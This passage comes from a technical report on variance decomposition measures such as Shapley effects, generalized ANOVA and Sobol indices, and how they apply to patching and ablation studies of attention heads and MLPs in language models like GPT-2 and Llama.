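Shapley effects also have the advantages of always summing to 100%, not changing under one-to-one rescaling of a variable, and existing even when some combinations of values never occur. In Owen and Prieur's example of the last point, one variable records whether a sea turtle is male and the other whether it is bearing eggs. The two are never both true, yet each has a Shapley effect. Their further objection that generalized ANOVA excludes correlated normal variables does not apply under the conditions of Il Idrissi and colleagues.

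Shapley effects have a serious limitation for studying interactions. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) says that the effect of a variable "takes into account both interactions and correlations", but neither can be recovered from that single number. For both the AND and the sum $A + B$, each head gets 50% of the output variance, although only the AND has an interaction.

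Unlike overall shares, Shapley effects also don't always add up when components are grouped. Suppose the output is $A$, and $B$ and $C$ are perfect copies of it. Each of the three has a Shapley effect of one third, so $B$ and $C$ have two thirds in total. If the analyst treats $B$ and $C$ as one component, its Shapley effect is one half. Computing Shapley effects exactly is also slow because it covers every subset of the heads. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* describes a faster algorithm that samples orders at random.

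### A correlated head that the network does not use

The measures disagree most clearly about $f = A$, where $B$ correlates with $A$ but has no effect on the output. $B$ explains 34.0% of the variance if it comes first and none if it comes after $A$, so its Shapley effect, the average over the two orders, is 17.0%. Generalized ANOVA assigns $B$ zero because the main effect of $B$ and the interaction are both zero.

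One argument for 17.0% is that someone who observed only $B$ could predict a third of the output variance. The Shapley effect is also more stable than the overall share. For the near-duplicate heads described earlier, each of which fires without the other on one input in a thousand, the overall share of $B$ is 0% if $f = A$ and about 50% for the AND, while its Shapley effects are 49.6% and 50%. This stability is an advantage when the data can barely distinguish the two functions.

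However, ablating $B$ never changes the output, so a researcher who saw 17.0% might look for a mechanism that isn't there. Cho and Joseph regard credit for unused inputs as a serious flaw in Shapley-based measures. In their example, the output is $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, and $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The Shapley effect of $x_3$ is 20.3%, while its overall share under generalized ANOVA would be 0.045%, nearly all of it correlative.

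This is consistent with the Shapley condition that gives zero to any "dummy", because a dummy here is a variable that never improves a *prediction*, whichever other variables are already known. The function ignores head $B$, but $B$ improves the prediction when $A$ is unknown, so it is not a dummy.

The generalized answer is better for the usual interpretability question of which components the network uses. The values of $f$ come from interventions, so a main effect of zero for $B$ reflects a causal fact, provided the heads disagree often enough to estimate the effect. The 17.0% would be useful for choosing which activations to monitor as predictors of the output.

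*Proportional marginal effects*, which Cho and Joseph attribute to Herin and colleagues (2024), are a compromise. They keep the non-negative shares that sum to 100% but weight the orders unequally. With two components, they divide the variance in proportion to the conditional total indices. An unused head has a total index of zero, so its share is also zero unless the other heads duplicate one another perfectly.

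Because of noise, an estimated total index is rarely exactly zero, so Cho and Joseph first select the inputs that appear to matter and then divide the variance among those alone. The method still evaluates every subset of the selected inputs and, like Shapley effects, does not give separate values for interactions.

The table gives the results for $A$ and $B$, in that order.

| Measure | AND | $f = A$ | $A - 0.3B$ |
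|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share of main effect | 40.6%, 40.6% | 100%, 0% | 111.5%, −11.5% |
| Conditional first-order index | 64.3%, 64.3% | 100%, 34.0% | 92.0%, 10.8% |
| Conditional total index | 35.7%, 35.7% | 66.0%, 0% | 89.2%, 8.0% |
| Shapley effect | 50%, 50% | 83.0%, 17.0% | 90.6%, 9.4% |
| Proportional marginal effect | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% | 91.7%, 8.3% |

Only the first row gives the AND's interaction a separate share (18.8%), and only the first row shows that $B$ works against $A$ in the last column.

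### From question to measure

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How much does each main effect or interaction vary on ordinary inputs? | Structural share |
| Does a term reinforce the others or cancel them? | Correlative share, with the covariance matrix of the terms |
| How does the output variance divide among main effects and interactions? | Overall share, reported with both of its parts |
| How well does one component predict the output by itself? | Conditional first-order index |
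| What does a component add once the others are known? | Conditional total index, from matched donors |
| How much new information does each component add in a known order? | Sequential decorrelation in that order |
| How should one divide predictive information among components, without negative shares? | Shapley effects |
| How should one do so without crediting unused components? | Proportional marginal effects |
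| Does the function itself contain an interaction? | Interaction contrast, or Sobol indices under independent resampling |

A head with a conditional total index near zero may be unused or merely duplicated, and the structural share distinguishes the two cases. For $f = A$, the total index and structural share of head $B$ are both zero. For $f = A + B$, with heads that each fire alone on 1% of inputs, the total index of $B$ is only 2.1%, but its structural share is 25.5%. The network uses $B$ in the second case, and ablating both heads together would have a much larger effect than ablating either one with a matched donor.

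## What patching studies of language models show about interactions

No published study appears to have fitted the full generalized decomposition to correlated activations inside a language model. The closest evidence comes from patching experiments, in which researchers replace the activations of some components with those from another prompt and compare the outputs. These experiments yield interaction contrasts between a few fixed states. The contrasts show that attention heads can interact strongly, but they don't measure how much these interactions contribute to output variance on ordinary inputs, because nobody has weighted the states by how often they occur.

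### One head and the rest of the network

Vaidyanathan and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean prompt, in which one name appears twice, and a corrupted prompt with the same template but three unrelated names. The output is the logit difference in favour of the clean prompt's correct name.

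As noted earlier, corrupting a head during a clean run can have a very different effect from restoring it during a corrupted run. Most patching studies measure only the first effect and read it as the head's own contribution. The two effects differ by

$$\text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).$$

The first number is the state of the head, and the second is the state of everything that reaches later layers by another route, where 1 means clean. This is the interaction contrast for the head and the rest of the network. The effect of corrupting a head therefore equals the effect of restoring it, which the paper calls the pure effect, plus this interaction.

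| Head | Role | Restoring it | Corrupting it | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the correct name | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the correct name | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | Steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L10H7 | Opposes the correct name | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

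Restoring L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9) raises the logit difference more than restoring any other head. It ranks only 12th of 144 heads by the effect of corruption, because the rest of the network can largely compensate for it when the prompt is clean. Corrupting L9H6 even improves the output. Corrupting L5H5 has a larger effect than restoring it alone, which does almost nothing because the heads that use its signal are still processing a prompt in which no name repeats.

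The size of these interactions also depends on the choice of prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's activation between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature (matrix of second derivatives) of the later computation. If the later computation is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, the interaction is zero. It is also small when the two prompts are similar. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the rank correlation between the two effects across all heads was 0.509. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, it rose to 0.919. In the larger GPT-2 medium, with unrelated names, it was 0.15.

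Measurements with the same formula cast doubt on a common test of interpretability methods. Researchers sometimes test methods on transformers compiled from short programs with Tracr, because the correct mechanism is known. In 99 of 129 such transformers, every interaction was below 0.00001 in size. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

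In these studies, all the patched activations in a run come from one corrupted prompt. This is subset resampling, which removes only the correlation between patched and unpatched components.

### Turning a contrast into a share of variance

The largest interaction in the study is between the 26 heads in a circuit that Wang and colleagues had earlier identified for this task and the other 118 heads. Ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75 and ablating the other heads lowers it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads lowers it less than ablating the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result is not due to a few odd prompts. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, but once it is ablated they push the model toward the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1.

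The interaction contrast between the two groups is about 2.5. To turn it into an ANOVA term, the experimenter has to choose how often each group stays intact. Suppose the experimenter makes this choice at random and independently for each group. Standard ANOVA on the four average outputs then gives these shares:

| Chance that a group stays intact | Circuit heads | Other heads | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
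| 50% | 88.4% | 0.2% | 11.4% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 6.4% | 2.6% |

Both rows use the same four outputs. With even chances, the help and harm from the other 118 heads nearly cancel, so their main effect almost disappears. With 90% chances, the circuit is usually present, so the other heads help more than they harm.

Averaging over prompts first also understates the interaction variance. For L9H9 with even chances, averaging the four outputs over all pairs and then decomposing them gives an interaction variance of $2.281^2/16 = 0.33$. The paper's confidence interval implies that the contrast has a standard deviation of about 1.06 across pairs, so decomposing each pair separately and then averaging would give 0.40.

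These shares describe a patching experiment, not ordinary use. In an ordinary run, a head and the rest of the network always process the same prompt, so "head clean, rest corrupted" never happens. Only two of the four states occur, as with the perfectly redundant heads earlier, so a main effect of the head is indistinguishable from a main effect of the rest under the natural distribution.

A decomposition for ordinary use would need different variables. The analyst would list particular heads instead of "the rest" and reduce each to a summary, such as how strongly it writes a name. The joint donors would have to come from a wide enough range of prompts that heads which always write a name together on one template sometimes do so separately.

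### Interactions that come from the wiring

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured pairs of heads. Four heads, including L8H6, steer later heads away from the repeated name, and nine earlier heads supply them with information about it. In all 36 pairs, each head mattered less once the other was gone. The interaction contrasts ranged from 0.004 to 0.503. (The paper reports pair interactions with the opposite sign, because it defines them by how much the loss from ablating both heads exceeds the sum of the separate losses.)

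A contrast of this kind does not show that the function $f$ contains an interaction. Suppose an earlier head adds 1 to the output on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later head subtracts half of whatever the earlier head added. The output is a plain sum of the two activations, so $f$ has no interaction. With nothing patched, the output is 0.5. Patching the earlier head gives 0, because the later head then has nothing to subtract. Patching only the later head gives 1, and patching both gives 0. The contrast is

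$$0.5 - 1 - 0 + 0 = -0.5.$$

The contrast is −0.5 because the later head recomputes when the earlier one changes. If the experimenter overwrites the later head with its recorded value of −0.5 while patching the earlier one, that run gives −0.5 instead of 0, and the contrast becomes zero. If the later head added half instead of subtracting it, the contrast with recomputation would be +0.5. The 36 positive contrasts could therefore come largely from heads passing a signal along. Repeating the runs with every listed head set to a fixed value would test this.

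The −2.281 contrast for L9H9 must come from nonlinearity in the later computation, since it would be zero if that computation were affine. The nonlinearity may lie in how later heads respond to L9H9. If the analyst also included those heads as variables and set their values, the part due to their response would no longer count as an interaction.

The pair measurements are still necessary because a head's interaction with the rest of the network doesn't show which components it interacts with. Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backups for the heads that copy the correct name. Three of the eight, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, interact negatively with the rest of the network, as expected of backups, but ablating the three main name-copying heads changes their effects by at most 0.02. L10H2 has only a small interaction with the rest (−0.07), but its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the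 main heads are ablated. The same ablation changes L11H2 from hurting the output by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

The effects of the opposing heads also depend on other heads. The harm from L10H7 falls by half without L8H6, and L10H7 becomes mildly helpful (0.27) without the main name-copying heads. Heads like this one could produce the negative shares described in the previous section.

The researchers found both kinds of relationship in a second task, in which GPT-2 has to complete a year so that it is later than one given earlier in the sentence. With mean ablation, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two. With resample ablation, the excess is similar, at 0.194, so here the interaction does not depend much on the replacement.

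### Backup heads

Backups matter for the choice of method because they may be both correlated with the heads they back up and able to replace them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the same eight backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Zeroing the three main heads lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Zeroing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

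Their method looks for backups by zeroing each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after zeroing the main heads, and ranking candidates by how much the size of the effect grows. For a candidate $u$ and a set $S$ of main heads, the change in effect is exactly

$$\Delta_u(S) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}.$$

Each $I$ is an interaction measured against the intact model, as in the expansion by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, rather than against an average, as in ANOVA. With three main heads, the sum has seven terms: three interactions between $u$ and one main head, three between $u$ and two main heads, and one among all four heads. The method measures only their total, so large terms of opposite sign could cancel.

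The researchers scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for zeroing heads one at a time in the intact model. A version using only the three pair interactions scored 0.927. That result is mildly encouraging for a decomposition that stops at pairs, although a ranking can be good even when the estimated effect sizes are inaccurate.

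Gong and colleagues also looked for backup heads without any ablation, by ranking heads by how strongly the size of their output correlates with that of the main heads. This ranking scored 0.93. Depth explains part of that score, because all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, the correlation ranking scored 0.776, while the ablation method still scored 0.909. Still, heads that can replace one another tend to be active together, so an analysis that assumes independence would be least reliable for some of the most interesting pairs.

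Gong and colleagues did not use the correlation in their effect sizes. Zero ablation does not depend on it, because the replacement is zero on every input. They also tried resampling each head's activation separately, which removes the correlation, and this version scored 0.961. But they drew only one activation per head and used it throughout, so the result is not an average over the product distribution.

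### Repair or standing opposition

Researchers often call such results self-repair, which implies that the network detects the damage and activates a backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that the compensating components do the same thing in the intact model as after an ablation, and that ablation only changes the signal they respond to.

They tested four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in one attribute. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a range of values,

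$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the difference between them. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = 0$ it does not distinguish true from false, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the partner statement. Every replacement value corresponds to some $\lambda$. With zero or mean ablation, the data determine that $\lambda$, and it can differ for every pair of statements.

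At each setting, the researchers measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the verdict. If $r$ were a dormant spare part, its contribution should stay flat and then rise once the core signal became weak enough. Instead it followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The researchers tested 81 later components, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the component contributed more as the core signal weakened. The researchers call these 52 components counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings explained 65% to 91% of the variation at settings not used in the fit, depending on the model. The researchers acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit equally well, so the results are stronger evidence that the contributions change gradually than that they change exactly linearly.

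On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. A head needs only a negative slope to qualify, so the term covers both heads that oppose the correct answer in the intact model and backups that already help a little and help more after an ablation.

The data of Gong and colleagues fit this account well. When they weakened the main heads in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output grew by 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points at each step, with no sign of a threshold. But the backups explain only part of the compensation. When they zeroed out the main heads, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads went from opposing the correct name (−0.77) to weakly supporting it (0.39), a gain of 1.17. Slightly more than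 half of the compensation among heads therefore came from outside the backup set.

The later head that subtracts half of an earlier head's contribution is a counterweight in this sense. An experimenter who ablates the earlier head sees a loss of 0.5 instead of 1 and might conclude that the network repaired half the damage. In a generalized ANOVA of $f$, the two heads would have main effects and no interaction, provided the later head also varied for other reasons. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many of the interactions that patching studies attribute to self-repair would become main effects that covary.

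Their study preserves the connections that make components correlated and measures their strength, but it does not estimate a joint distribution. The model's weights partly reflect this strength. Across the 81 components, the size of the slope had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how closely a component's input weights align with the core neuron's output. The researchers tested their four main models on only one task and one answer position. They also chose components whose output weights relate to words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 components with positive slopes may not hold for components in general.

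### The interchange index and its bound

Guo and colleagues came closer to a variance decomposition. They divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each layer, and replaced one group's output at the final position with that from a matched donor. Their index is

$$\text{ST}(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap},g})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

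which has the form of the total Sobol index. They also computed a version with zero in place of the donor's activation and compared the two.

On a factual recall task, the MLP in layer 0 ranked first of the 24 groups by the interchange index. Three standard methods, including zero ablation, ranked it 9th, 11th and 13th. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", replacing this MLP's output with its output on a donor prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from first place to 95th. Varying the donors showed that the MLP carries more information about the type of fact than about the subject. Its index was 0.214 when the donors differed in both, 0.172 when they had the same subject, and 0.081 when they asked for the same type of fact. The attention heads in layer 9 showed the reverse pattern, and their index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the donors had the same subject.

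For the layer-0 MLP, the interchange index was 2.31 times the zero-ablation index. The researchers take this as a sign that the MLP transports content, since wrong content does more damage than no content. But most of that ratio may be a mathematical consequence of swapping activations. A swap changes an activation by the difference between two draws, which has twice the variance of one draw if the draws are independent. If the output responded linearly and the component's average activation had no effect, the ratio would be 2 even if the MLP had no special role. The change of rank is therefore better evidence than the ratio.

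Like any total index, this one combines main effects with interactions. Its connection to correlation comes from the bound mentioned earlier, on its distance from the ideal Sobol index $\text{ST}^\star$ under the product distribution:

$$\big|\text{ST} - \text{ST}^\star\big| \le \frac{16B\,\varepsilon_{\text{int}} + 3\,\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}}{v_0}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest absolute value of the output, and $v_0$ is a lower limit on the output variance under the product distribution. The interchange error $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ measures how far a swap is from an exact replacement. The dependence error $\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$ must be at least as large as the difference in output variance between the natural and product distributions, and at least as large as their difference in mean squared change after a swap. The bound also requires $4B\varepsilon_{\text{int}} + \varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$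 to be at most half of $v_0$.

The two heads of the running example show how demanding this is. The output variance is 0.21 on ordinary inputs and 0.1344 under the product distribution, a difference of 0.0756. The mean squared change after resampling $A$ with a random donor is 0.22, compared with 0.192 under the product distribution, so the dependence error is 0.0756. Half of $v_0$ is smaller, at 0.0672, so the bound does not apply even with no interchange error. Computing it anyway would allow an error of 1.69, although the ideal index cannot exceed 1. The actual gap between the two indices is 0.19.

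Guo and colleagues checked the bound on a small artificial network in which they could adjust how strongly one group of activations fed into the other. They left out the settings that broke the condition on $\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}$. In the remaining 16, the error always stayed below the bound, and when there was no interchange error, it grew roughly in proportion to the dependence error. This supports the theorem but does not show how large the dependence error is in GPT-2. One could estimate it by giving each of the 24 groups its own donor and comparing the resulting output variance with the ordinary output variance.

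### What an index above 1 means

Guo and colleagues do not interpret groups whose index exceeds 1, the warning sign mentioned earlier. In GPT-2 small, the index exceeded 1 for 3 of 72 group-task pairs, all in layer 0 and none on factual recall. The cause could be unnatural combinations of activations, a small sample, or an unstable variance estimate.

The index can exceed 1 without any malfunction in the network, because two correlated components may normally oppose each other. Suppose the output is $A - B$ for the two heads of the running example. On ordinary inputs, the heads usually agree and cancel, which keeps the output variance at 0.20. Resampling $A$ from random donors breaks the agreement, and half the mean squared change in the output is 0.24. The index is therefore $0.24/0.20 = 1.2$, even though the function is the same simple difference for every combination of values.

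A value below 1 does not prove safety either. If the two heads were perfectly redundant and the network computed their AND, a random donor for $A$ would give an index of 0.5, with no warning that some of the combinations used to compute it never occur on ordinary inputs.

### Independent prompt variables and dependent concept scores

Experimenters can avoid correlation by decomposing over variables they control. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts in which a conference runs from a date in one month to a date in another, and the model must supply the month that falls the same length of time after a date in a third month. If the first two months are January and March and the third is May, the answer is July. They ran all $12^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations of the three months, so the months were exactly independent.

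They then applied standard functional ANOVA layer by layer, with the months as the variables and the activation at the last word of the prompt as the output. In the middle layers, the interaction between the first two months depended mainly on the difference between them, which the prompt never states. From layer 18 onward (the layers are numbered 0 to 31), the three-way interaction depended mainly on the correct answer.

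Because each term is a vector, the researchers could subtract it from the activation and let the model continue. Removing the interaction between the first two months hurt accuracy most in layers 15 to 17, while removing the three-way interaction hurt it after layer 17. When the researchers kept only the average activation and the three-way interaction in the later layers, the correct answer was among the model's top three guesses more than 85.4% of the time, the rate for the unmodified model.

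The other two pair interactions depended just as clearly on the difference between their months, but removing them had little effect. A clear pattern in an ANOVA term is therefore not evidence that the network uses the term. This is also true of terms that an analyst fits to correlated activations. The analyst can test whether the network uses a fitted term by subtracting it and checking whether the output changes.

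Arora and colleagues removed correlation by design, so their results do not show how the terms would look under natural frequencies. In ordinary text, a conference usually starts and ends in the same month or in neighbouring ones. Weighting the prompts to match would strongly correlate the first two months in each prompt, and decomposing the same activations would then require the generalized version. When they measured the relative size of the terms, they also left out prompts with repeated months. This makes the months dependent, so the reported sizes are not exact shares of variance.

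*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* keeps the correlation instead. A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a list of concepts that people can name and makes its prediction from those scores. These internal scores depend on one another because they describe the same image, much as attention heads do because they respond to the same text. The paper applies the Hoeffding decomposition to these dependent scores, which makes it the closest existing example of the method in this report. The task is easier than it would be for attention heads because each score is a single number and the prediction depends only on the scores. An analyst can therefore compute the prediction for any combination of scores without patching a network or averaging over recipients.
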